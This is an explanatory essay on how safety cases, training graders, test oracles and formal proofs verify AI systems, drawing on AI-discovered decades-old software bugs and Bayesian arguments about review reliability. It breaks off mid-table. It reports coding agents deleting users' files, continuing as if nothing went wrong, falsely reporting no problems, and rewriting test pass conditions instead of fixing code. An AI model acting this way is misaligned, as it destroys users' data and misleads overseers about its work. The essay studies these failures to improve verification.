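# What AI-discovered, long-hidden software bugs imply for trusting the verification of AI systems

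## What do safety cases, graders and formal proofs claim about an AI system?

Verification, in the broad sense, is any procedure that gives grounds to believe a system meets a requirement. Code review, testing, outside audits and mathematical proofs all count, though specialists in formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs) often reserve the word for proof. AI developers rely on several such procedures when they decide whether to release a model or let it control someone's computer.

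In 2026, AI systems found thousands of serious errors in software that people had reviewed and tested for years, which gave people a reason to look at these procedures again. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. An error that nobody has noticed yet is called a latent defect. The arguments, scoring systems and proofs that people use to check programs can also contain latent defects.

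The discoveries invite an inference that reaches well beyond operating systems:

1. Experts reviewed and tested this code for decades.
2. A serious bug survived in it all the same.
3. So expert review and testing are weaker than people believed.
4. The checks on AI systems rest on similar review and testing.
5. So those checks deserve less confidence than they now get.

Each line of argument needs to be tested separately. The first question is how many people actually read the faulty code and what they were looking for. The second is how far one surviving bug should lower confidence in a whole method. The third is whether checking an AI system resembles reading source code at all, which depends on what the checks are meant to establish, and this differs considerably between safety cases, graders and formal proofs.

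A simple requirement illustrates the differences. Suppose a company sells an AI coding assistant, a language model that can run commands on the customer's machine, and it must never delete a user's files. Real assistants break this rule. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 207 of them, somebody had suffered harm or demonstrated an attack, and 39% of those cases involved deletion. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", which is also the usual shorthand for the user's home directory. It did not mark the character as part of a name, so it deleted the home directory. Where the reports recorded the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so asking the assistant whether it has deleted anything is a weak check.

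### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks for AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" (ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). "Compelling" and "comprehensible" describe an effect on a reader, so human judgement is part of what a safety case is, as well as part of how people check one.

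Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some property of the system. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim in question. For the coding assistant a first attempt might run as follows:

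- **Claim:** the assistant will not delete a customer's files.
- **Argument:** files disappear only when the assistant runs a delete command, and a filter blocks delete commands.
- **Evidence:** a log in which the filter stopped all 10,000 attempts to run `rm`, the standard Unix delete command.

The claim can be false even if the log is accurate. Zhong and colleagues point out that blocking `rm` still leaves `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other ways to delete files. Files can also be lost without a delete command. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a product manager's report that Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant, tried and failed to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and ran a series of move commands that overwrote all but one of the files. Safety engineers call such gaps defeaters, meaning reasons why a step in a safety case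 may fail even though its evidence is true, and a latent defect in a safety case is very often a defeater that nobody recorded.

A larger safety case has more places where a flaw can go unnoticed. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a case for a fictional robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months, where harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. The draft allots half of that probability, 1 in 20,000, to harm that involves human malice. It splits the other half, for harm without human malice, equally between the agent's mistakes and its scheming (covertly pursuing aims its operator does not share), at 1 in 40,000 each.

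The sums are simple, but they hold only if every harmful scenario falls under some branch. Counting a scenario twice would make the total too cautious, whereas a scenario that belongs to no branch is left out of the total, and a reader can find it only by thinking of it. Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters for their own case, including that nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. Another concerns the automated tools meant to inspect the agent's code. The tools count as independent in the case because the engineers picked them to be different, but if they all miss the same things, together they catch no more than one tool would.

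People decide what counts as harm, how to divide the claim, when the evidence is enough and whether the list of defeaters is complete. Perhaps few of those people are outsiders. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### Graders

A safety case is written for someone who has to make a decision about a system. A grader is used earlier, during training. It scores the model's output, and training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. For the coding assistant, the grader could be a person who reads a record of each session, or another AI model with written instructions to mark down any loss of data. It could also be a test suite that fills a folder with dummy files, lets the assistant work, and counts the files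 afterwards.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used way of turning human opinion into a score. People compare two outputs for the same request and mark the better one. Developers then fit a separate neural network, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each output a score r, and in the usual version the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The developers then train the AI model to produce outputs that get high scores. People never look at most of those outputs, so the reward model judges them in people's place by extrapolating from the comparisons people did make.

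A grade shows only that a particular output got a particular score on one occasion. To conclude that "the assistant does not delete files", one has to assume that the score reflects whether that requirement is met and that behaviour in training carries over to customers' machines. People's judgement affects the grade through their comparisons, their instructions to an AI judge, or their choice of what to include in a test suite.

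A latent defect in a grader is a gap between the score it gives and the requirement it is meant to measure. Suppose raters see an assistant's closing summary but not the disk. A session that destroyed a folder and ended with a cheerful report then looks the same to them as one that went well, and the reward model learns to favour cheerful reports. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. They also found agents that had rewritten the pass conditions of tests instead of repairing the program. Reward hacking means scoring well with a grader without doing what it was meant to measure. A grader's defects are more serious than those of an ordinary measuring instrument because training pushes the model towards whatever the grader wrongly rewards.

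### Oracles and fuzzing

The test suite that counts files contains an oracle, a mechanical test of whether a suspected failure is real. Good oracles are scarce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that anyone can generate random inputs for a program, but it is hard to know whether the output is correct.

Fuzzing avoids the difficulty by feeding a program masses of random input and checking only whether it breaks. Carlini and colleagues give the example of FFmpeg, a video-processing library that security researchers test with millions of randomly generated files while watching for crashes. A crash is an excellent oracle because nobody needs to know what the right output would have been. Researchers often add a memory-error detector, which raises an alarm when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, even if the program would otherwise have kept running.

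A crash oracle misses failures that do not crash the program. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that such oracles need no specification and scale to very long runs, but mostly catch failures that surface as the program runs. An assistant that deletes the wrong folder does not crash, so a crash oracle would not detect the error even over a million random requests. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), any statistical guarantee from fuzzing covers only the kinds of failure that the oracle can recognise.

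Testers can do better by comparing runs, which is called metamorphic testing. They might give the assistant the same task twice, adding an unrelated photograph to the folder the second time, and check that the photograph is still there at the end and that everything else came out the same. They don't need to know the correct answer in advance, but they do need to think of a relation that should hold between the two runs.

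Oracles are programs, so they have bugs too. *TinyMonOS* (2026), a paper about an AI-written operating system of the same name, reports 12 defects in the project's own tests. One test kept passing although a multiplication instruction was broken, because the test wrote its data and read it back with the same wrong formula. Another never ran because its entry lacked an expected result. Some improvised checks printed a success message after an earlier step had failed. No other test exposed any of these three faults. The AI agent doing the work noticed them by reading the output.

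A faulty safeguard can also cause damage while it is being tested. In *Bad news* (August 2026), the developer Sebastien Guillemot described asking an Anthropic model for a way to stop AI agents from filling the disk with temporary files. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote a "safe" delete script that was supposed to be unable to delete anything outside the temporary folder. To prove this, the model ran the script on Guillemot's home directory, and the script deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* puts the loss at 700 GB, although Guillemot later recovered a good deal of the data from fragments. The test's oracle, which was whether the files still existed, correctly identified a real defect.

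If the files had survived, the result would have shown much less. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, a complete test would take more than 10,000 years. His remark is a little too strong, because if a function has only a few possible inputs, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* observes, one can try them all. That isn't possible for a coding assistant, whose input can be any request in any wording, together with any arrangement of files on the disk.

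Dijkstra also noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p^N. If a program has a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, the whole program has about a 37% chance of being correct.

### Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra argued that debugging is inadequate and that programmers must prove their programs correct. He proposed reasoning from a program's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

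A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. In the running example, the easiest part to reason about is a small gatekeeper program that every file operation must pass through, rather than the language model behind it. Let F be the set of files the user has when the assistant starts. A first specification could be: for every file f in F and every state s that the disk can reach while the assistant works, f exists in s. A formal proof of this is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A proof checker is a program that goes through the chain and accepts or rejects it. The core of the checker, which applies the rules, is called its kernel.

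A formal proof about the gatekeeper supports a much stronger claim than any test can. It covers every file and every reachable state, including those nobody thought of, and no person has to follow the steps to be sure they are valid. For Dijkstra's multiplier, finding and checking a proof would replace 10,000 years of exhaustive testing.

But the theorem covers only the specification as written. A gatekeeper that let the assistant empty every file to zero bytes would satisfy it, since each file would still exist. This is a realistic worry, because overwriting and emptying files (44%) was more common than deletion (39%) in the cases that Zhong and colleagues studied. A second version of the specification could require that the contents of f stay the same unless the user approves the change.

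Suppose the company finds this too strict and adds an exception for anything inside a test folder. In September 2026 SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported on an agent that was rebuilding a test environment. The environment contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other places on the disk. The agent followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of them in under two minutes. If the specification counts everything reachable through a test folder as part of that folder, a gatekeeper that allowed these deletions would meet the specification, and the proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

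Nobody therefore needs to assess the reasoning line by line, as the reader of a safety case does, but people still choose the statement to be proved and decide whether the mathematical model of the disk matches the disk in the machine. *Assurances in Software Testing* draws a parallel with oracles, since a program is correct only relative to its specification, much as a test result is good only for the failures its oracle can detect. A proof's trusted base is everything, including hardware, that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. The careless exception for test folders would be a latent defect in that base, as would a soundness bug, which is a fault that lets the checker accept a proof of something false. A checker with such a bug could approve the theorem about the gatekeeper even though some sequence of commands would still wipe the disk.

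## What have AI systems found that decades of human review missed?

The 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD is probably the best documented of the 2026 discoveries. Carlini and his colleagues at Anthropic explained how it works after a fix was released, and the programmer who added the faulty code in 1998 has also written about it. The two accounts show roughly what a reviewer would have had to notice.

### The OpenBSD bug

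The bug is in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that gets most internet traffic to its destination complete and in order. TCP numbers the data it sends, and the receiving machine acknowledges what has arrived. Originally, the receiver could only acknowledge everything up to the first gap. If packet 3 got lost and packets 4 to 10 arrived, the receiver could acknowledge only packets 1 and 2, and the sender then sent 4 to 10 again. In 1996 engineers proposed selective acknowledgement, or SACK, which lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges of data. OpenBSD added it in 1998.

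A machine that sends data with SACK has to track the gaps in what the receiver has acknowledged, and OpenBSD stores these gaps as a list of "holes". If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the code goes through the list, shrinks or deletes the holes that the acknowledgement fills, and adds a hole at the end if there is a new gap further on.

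A crash needed a combination of three facts about this code:

- The code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was within the data in transit, but it didn't check the start. This is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.
- If a single acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also added a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to a list entry that no longer existed. That looks impossible, since the start of the range would have to be no later than the start of the hole and also beyond the highest byte acknowledged so far.
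- TCP's numbers are 32 bits long and begin again at zero after about 4.3 billion, so "earlier" and "later" work as they do on a clock face. Two o'clock is plainly later than one o'clock, but seven o'clock is six hours from one o'clock in either direction. OpenBSD's comparison gave the right answer for numbers less than half a circle apart, and genuine TCP numbers always are.

The code didn't check the start of the range, so a malformed acknowledgement could carry a number about half a circle away from the real data. The code then got the comparison wrong twice, treated the number as both earlier and later than it should be, and crashed the machine.

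Competent people missed this bug for understandable reasons. A reviewer who spotted the missing check would have been right that it made no difference to ordinary traffic. A reviewer who worried about the empty list could have shown with ordinary arithmetic that the dangerous case never arises. The comparison is correct for every number that a well-behaved machine sends. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, and a reviewer would find the crash only by doubting all of them together. A safety case could hide a fault in the same way, if a reader approves one step on an assumption that another step breaks.

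Random testing was also unlikely to find the bug. Niels Provos, the programmer who committed the code, later reproduced the bug and described the work in a post for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. The trigger depended on a difference of two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion. Yet once an AI model had written a small program to test the right function, the program tried the possible values in seconds. The search needed little computing power, but somebody first had to suspect that function.

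### How the search worked

In a fairly simple set-up, Carlini and colleagues put a project's source code on an isolated system, gave Claude Mythos Preview access to it, and provided a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at possible faults and ran the program to test its guesses. It then produced either a bug report with a demonstration or a report that it had found nothing.

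The researchers first had the model score every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins would get a 5. Copies of the model then started on the high-scoring files, each taking a different one so that they wouldn't report the same bug hundreds of times. Finally, another copy read the reports and removed those that were correct but trivial.

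A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced the SACK bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the SACK bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The total for all the runs is therefore the fairer measure of what the search cost.

*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a script that went through every source file in the Linux kernel and told the model each time that the bug was probably in that file. The search found a 23-year-old flaw in the kernel's network file-sharing code that could let an attacker read the kernel's private memory. Finding it took a detailed understanding of the file-sharing protocol, because the attack needs two cooperating machines.

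### Bugs that survived fuzzing and audits

It is harder to argue that nobody had looked properly at FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have fuzzed heavily. The bug there is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices. The decoder keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table holds numbers up to 65,535, and the programmers had used 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice has the same number as that marker, so the decoder treats a non-existent neighbouring block as real and writes outside its own memory.

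cloudmagazin (2026) reports that five million automated tests had overlooked this bug. The number is less impressive than it sounds. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, and if practically none of the test files had many more, the five-millionth test had no better chance of triggering the fault than the first. What matters is the detection probability of each test for this particular defect, and here it was close to zero. The bug was also a modest one. Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical and think it would be difficult to turn into a working attack. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, at a cost of about $10,000, found a number of other vulnerabilities as well.

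The most serious of the old bugs is in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the firmware that runs when a computer is switched on. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a wrong length calculation in the code that loads an operating system over a network. An oversized error message can overflow a fixed block of memory, and an attacker on the network might then run code before the operating system loads. EDK II's maintainers rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

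The faulty calculation dates from April 2008. Anthropic says maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it, as reported in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026). In May 2026, Google's firmware team found the bug with a review system built on its Gemini models. In early September, an unreleased Anthropic model found it again from the source code alone, without crash reports. That two companies with different models and tools found the same bug within about four months is a clue to how many others remain. According to Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), the fix may take months to reach machines in use.

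Some old bugs had fewer chances to be caught. The Hacker News reports that the EDK II networking package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and that in February 2026 the project ranked it as its most urgent unmaintained package. Researchers had still examined the package, and in January 2024 they disclosed nine other bugs in it. All nine were in its code for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Programmers had copied the faulty length calculation into that code in 2010, but the researchers did not report it.

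A bug's age can depend on which event is counted as its start. Early coverage called the EDK II flaw 16 years old because it counted from the 2010 copy. In FFmpeg, the choice of marker behind the bug dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when somebody reorganised the code in 2010, so earlier reviewers had no vulnerability to find.

Age is also a poor measure of how hard a bug is to find. A fault can evidently last for 13 years because nobody checks the obvious place. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) describes a hole in Secure Boot, the standard meant to stop a computer from starting with tampered software. For 13 of the standard's 14 years, even a novice could bypass it with old start-up programs that Microsoft had left signed as trustworthy, although they were known to be defective. Researchers at the security firm ESET found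 the hole by identifying 11 of these programs.

Someone may have found some of these "missed" bugs earlier. The record shows only that nobody reported them, and an intelligence agency or a criminal group that found one would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### How many bugs, and how serious?

A few well-chosen examples could come from a lucky search, but Project Glasswing provides larger numbers. Anthropic launched the project in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. About a month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, though outsiders can't check most of these.

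Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is easier to assess. By May the model had flagged 23,019 possible bugs and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Assessors, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 to be real. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) gives 1,726 confirmed flaws for the same period, probably because it also counts lower-rated bugs.

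Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard with later totals. They include findings from other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview, and on 2 November they stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged as candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
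| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed to be valid, but they reviewed only about a sixth of all candidates. Anthropic prioritizes candidates that look serious, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample, and the 94.2% rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 31,590. Anthropic also reported 3,225 bugs to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for that.

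"Valid" is also defined broadly here, to include bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that maintainers will probably never fix, for example because no attacker could reach the code. Anthropic says that the number of patches is a more reliable measure of impact, although it lags behind. The broad definition is less of a problem for judging human review than for judging danger, because an unreachable bug is still an error that reviewers overlooked, or perhaps noticed and didn't think worth mentioning.

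Severity ratings fall as the assessors get further from Anthropic. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that their contractors had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. In May, the outside assessors confirmed as high or critical only 62.4% of the bugs the model had rated that way. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers for bugs where Anthropic's public ledger had both. The model had rated 91.5% of these bugs high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. These three comparisons don't quite measure the same thing, and maintainers may be inclined to play down faults in their own work, though they also know best which parts of a program an attacker can reach.

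Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also doubts the high rate of valid findings. In September the ledger listed 202 fixed bugs and 245 withdrawn ones. Duplicates may partly explain how so many findings could be withdrawn despite a high valid rate, because a finding that duplicates an earlier report counts as valid but Anthropic might still withdraw it. But Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patches when the ledger listed 202.

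Maintainers' experiences vary a great deal. Garrity recounts that Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences and one was a real vulnerability. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, had better results. It found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and Anthropic says that Cloudflare's team considers the false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers.

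Mozilla's record with the Firefox browser is somewhere in between. In a two-week search in January 2026, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. In April the number of bugs jumped to 423, of which Mythos had found 271. According to R&D World, only three of the 271 warranted their own entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Developers sometimes put several bugs under one entry, so the number of entries is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that 271 is a poor count of the dangerous vulnerabilities in Firefox.

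Whatever the exact proportion of serious bugs, there were enough real ones to overwhelm the people who fix them, which is hard to explain as a handful of lucky finds. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes how dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in mid-May to discuss Project Glasswing while the company raced to repair weaknesses that Mythos had found in its code. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

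### Is this superhuman?

Someone who calls these results superhuman may mean that no person could have found the bugs, or that no person could have found so many so cheaply. The difference matters for checking AI systems, because giving human reviewers more time won't help if people can't see faults of this kind, but it might help a good deal if they can and nobody is paid to look.

People seem able to understand these bugs. The OpenBSD crash can be explained in a few paragraphs, with no math harder than clock arithmetic. But explaining a bug is much easier than finding it, so this doesn't settle whether human reviewers could have found them.

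Provos's experiment is more informative. He argues in a post for APNIC that finding such bugs depends largely on how the work is organised, and that the ability isn't confined to restricted models like Mythos. He built a system in which one AI agent directs several others and keeps a written journal of what they have tried. An early version using Claude Sonnet 4.6, an ordinary commercial model, identified the SACK bug by reading the code but didn't demonstrate it. Provos then worked directly with Opus 4.6, which reproduced the crash on a running copy of OpenBSD with some manual steering.

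A weakness of this replication is that Provos knew the bug existed and pointed the system at the old code that contained it, whereas Mythos had to search a whole operating system. Recognising a fault in suspicious code takes much less work than deciding which code to suspect.

His later results don't have that problem. After he improved the system, it found previously unreported bugs in four widely used open-source projects, all of which had been through years of fuzzing and security review. For one of these searches he switched to GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI whose weights anyone can download. The model found an 18-year-old flaw in a basic software library, in code that cuts a number short while allocating memory, though Provos needed a stronger model and his own guidance to work out how serious the flaw was.

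In Anthropic's own test, Carlini and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos caused 595. Mythos also took complete control of ten programs, while neither of the others took complete control of any. These results make it harder to accept the security writer Bruce Schneier's claim, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that the supposed superiority of Mythos at finding vulnerabilities is "just not true", though he fairly complains that Anthropic won't release the details behind its figures. Repeated attempts can't easily explain the gap, since every model had one per entry point, but equal numbers of attempts needn't mean equal amounts of money or computing.

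So the quality of the model matters, and below some minimum, no amount of organisation seems to help. Provos also tried a small model that could run on an ordinary workstation, and it couldn't operate his system at all. Fuzzers support the same conclusion. They can keep trying inputs for longer than any AI model and cost far less per attempt, but they missed the FFmpeg bug for 16 years.

The models follow roughly the same routine as a human security researcher, but with more patience. InfoQ (2026) reports a comparison by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek. Static analysers, which examine code without running it, produce long lists of possible faults that people must sort at great expense. Fuzzers produce crashes with no context, which can stay unresolved for months. AI agents form a guess about the code, take steps to confirm it and explain how an attacker could reach the fault. A good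 human researcher does this too, but would not do it for every file in the Linux kernel, and would soon stop believing repeated claims that the bug was probably in the file at hand.

The low price of AI searches makes that thoroughness possible. The thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. A specialist who spent one working day on each would need more than four years of full-time work, which a volunteer project could hardly pay for. Provos puts the cost of a single investigation of a medium-sized program at $30 with Sonnet 4.6 and $150 with Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 cost about the same as Sonnet, although it used more than twice as much text to reach its conclusions.

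This evidence suggests that AI systems offer roughly the insight of a competent specialist, at a price low enough for people to apply it everywhere. The scale of their work can fairly be called superhuman, but it is much less clear that any single discovery can. The long survival of these bugs is therefore weak evidence that human reviewers could not have found them, and better evidence that few people with the right skills ever spent a day on the right file.

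Finding bugs with little effort also depends on being able to check them with little effort. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a memory-error detector separates real bugs from imagined ones. All 112 reports from Opus 4.6 that they sent to Mozilla turned out to be real. The models also find other kinds of bugs. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, Mythos found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, which could make a fake bank site look genuine. But most of the bugs with public entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, and for those a thousand wrong guesses do little harm because a machine can reject them with almost no effort.

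## How far should an old bug lower confidence in the review that missed it?

Finding and fixing an old bug should raise our confidence in the program, which now has one error fewer, but lower our confidence in the review that missed it. We should also trust everything else that the same people checked in the same way less.

If the SACK bug in OpenBSD is a good reason to trust expert review less, that reason applies wherever people rely on expert review, including for AI systems. The patch, however, fixes only OpenBSD and does not improve a safety case or a grader. How much the bug should lower confidence depends on how likely each review was to detect it and on whether the reviewers tended to miss the same things. The number of reviewers matters less than one might expect.

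### What a clean review is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. It needs the claim's probability before that evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains a certain serious defect. Ten people review it independently and find nothing. If each review has detection probability d, the chance that all ten miss a defect that is there is (1 − d)^10. If the defect isn't there, they are bound to find nothing (ignoring false alarms). The probability that the program has the defect after all ten reviews is therefore:

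0.5 × (1 − d)^10 ÷ [0.5 × (1 − d)^10 + 0.5]

If each of the ten experts has a 30% chance of detecting a defect, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, and their approval lowers the probability of a defect from 50% to about 3%. If each has a 2% chance, all ten miss it 82% of the time, and their approval lowers the probability only to 45%.

Both calculations assume that one reviewer missing a defect doesn't make the next reviewer more likely to miss it. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that this defect, if it exists, is of a kind all reviewers miss, and that otherwise each reviewer has a 30% chance of detecting it. The chance that all ten miss it is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or 22%, and the probability of a defect after ten clean reviews is about 18%.

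| Clean reviews | 30% detection | 2% detection | 30% detection, 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 49% | 43% |
| 5 | 14% | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 45% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 40% | 17% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 12% | 17% |

With the shared blind spot, the probability never drops below 16.7%, however many people look. Halving the blind spot from 20% to 10% would lower the probability to 11% with only ten reviewers. With about 80 or more reviews, reviewers who each catch only 2% of defects but miss different ones give more assurance than reviewers who each catch 30% but share the 20% blind spot.

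Engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to make software safer by writing it several times. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes a proposal to run separately written versions of a program side by side and choose the output by vote. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 uses and their failures were independent, all three would fail together once in a billion uses. But experiments and theory both showed that separate versions fail together too often to ignore. Engineers can't measure a joint failure rate low enough to be useful, and they have largely abandoned the idea.

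### What one surviving bug is worth

The same rule can be used in reverse, to judge the quality of reviews from a bug they missed. Suppose a program began with ten serious bugs and has been through ten reviews. Its manager thinks the reviews are equally likely to have been strong, each with a 30% chance of catching any given bug, or weak, each with a 2% chance. Somebody then searches the program with a method that always finds a bug if any is left, finds one and stops.

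Strong reviews would have missed at least one of the ten bugs about 25% of the time, and weak reviews almost always. The probability that the reviews were weak therefore rises from 50% to 80%.

Before the search, the manager should have expected 4.2 bugs to remain, the average of 0.3 for strong reviews and 8.2 for weak ones. Afterwards, the manager should expect 5.8, even though fixing the bug improved the program. For a second program that the same people reviewed and nobody has searched since, the expected number rises from 4.2 to 6.6, and no repair offsets the increase. An AI company's safety case is in the same position as the second program, to the extent that its reviewers work like the code's reviewers.

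How far the discovery should lower confidence in the reviews depends heavily on how many serious bugs the program started with. If it started with one and that bug survived, the probability that the reviews were weak rises to 97%. If it started with a hundred, the probability rises only to 51%, because even strong reviews would miss about three, and a thorough search would be nearly certain to find one of those.

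Operating systems are more like the program with a hundred bugs. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), counted 10.1 million lines of code in the May 1998 version of OpenBSD, including bundled software. In a program that size, the survival of one serious bug is very weak evidence about the people who reviewed it. The number of serious bugs that survived and the number the reviewers caught would be much better evidence.

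The number of bugs a review caught is usually unknown. Ozment and Schechter mention that OpenBSD's developers did an extensive security audit before version 2.2 and fixed many vulnerabilities without reporting them, so nobody can count those bugs when calculating how well the audit worked. A bug that survives for 27 years gets international coverage, while one that a reviewer catches before release leaves at most a comment in an archive.

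The famous bugs are famous partly because they are old. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings, and the best known is the 27-year-old bug. In a set that large, at least one bug is likely to have gone unnoticed for an unusually long time, so the age of the oldest is weak evidence of how well the reviewers did overall. The whole set of findings is fairer evidence, and several dozen in an operating system of that size may even be to the reviewers' credit, although the search concentrated on the files that looked riskiest.

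### How often do reviewers find a flaw that is there?

Researchers can measure detection probability directly by planting a flaw and counting how many people notice it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues did this in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program. Nobody told them the study was about security.

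Eighty of the reviewers were given code with an SQL injection flaw, which appears in textbooks and even in popular culture. The code put text from outside the program directly into a database query, so an attacker could add their own commands. Of these reviewers, 52 (65%) found the flaw. The other 66 reviewed code that let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days and be paid for them, and 14 (21%) found that flaw.

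Both flaws come from failing to check input, and reviewers were randomly assigned to one or the other. The difference in detection rates shows how people who never talk to each other can share blind spots, because some flaws are harder for nearly everybody to find. Suppose a program is equally likely to contain either flaw. The average detection probability is 43%, and if that were the rate for both flaws, ten reviewers would all miss the flaw about 0.4% of the time. At the actual rates, they would almost never all miss the SQL injection but would all miss the negative number 9% of the time, for an average of 4.6%. Using the average detection probability therefore makes the chance that all ten miss the flaw look about 13 times smaller than it is.

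The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Of the 80 who had missed it the first time, 60 still didn't find it. About half of all participants found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also planted, so inattention is not a good explanation for the misses.

A later experiment suggests that the instructions people start with matter much more. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people a code change with two planted flaws. The change put sensitive information into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

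| Instructions | Found the leaking message | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 3% | 21% |
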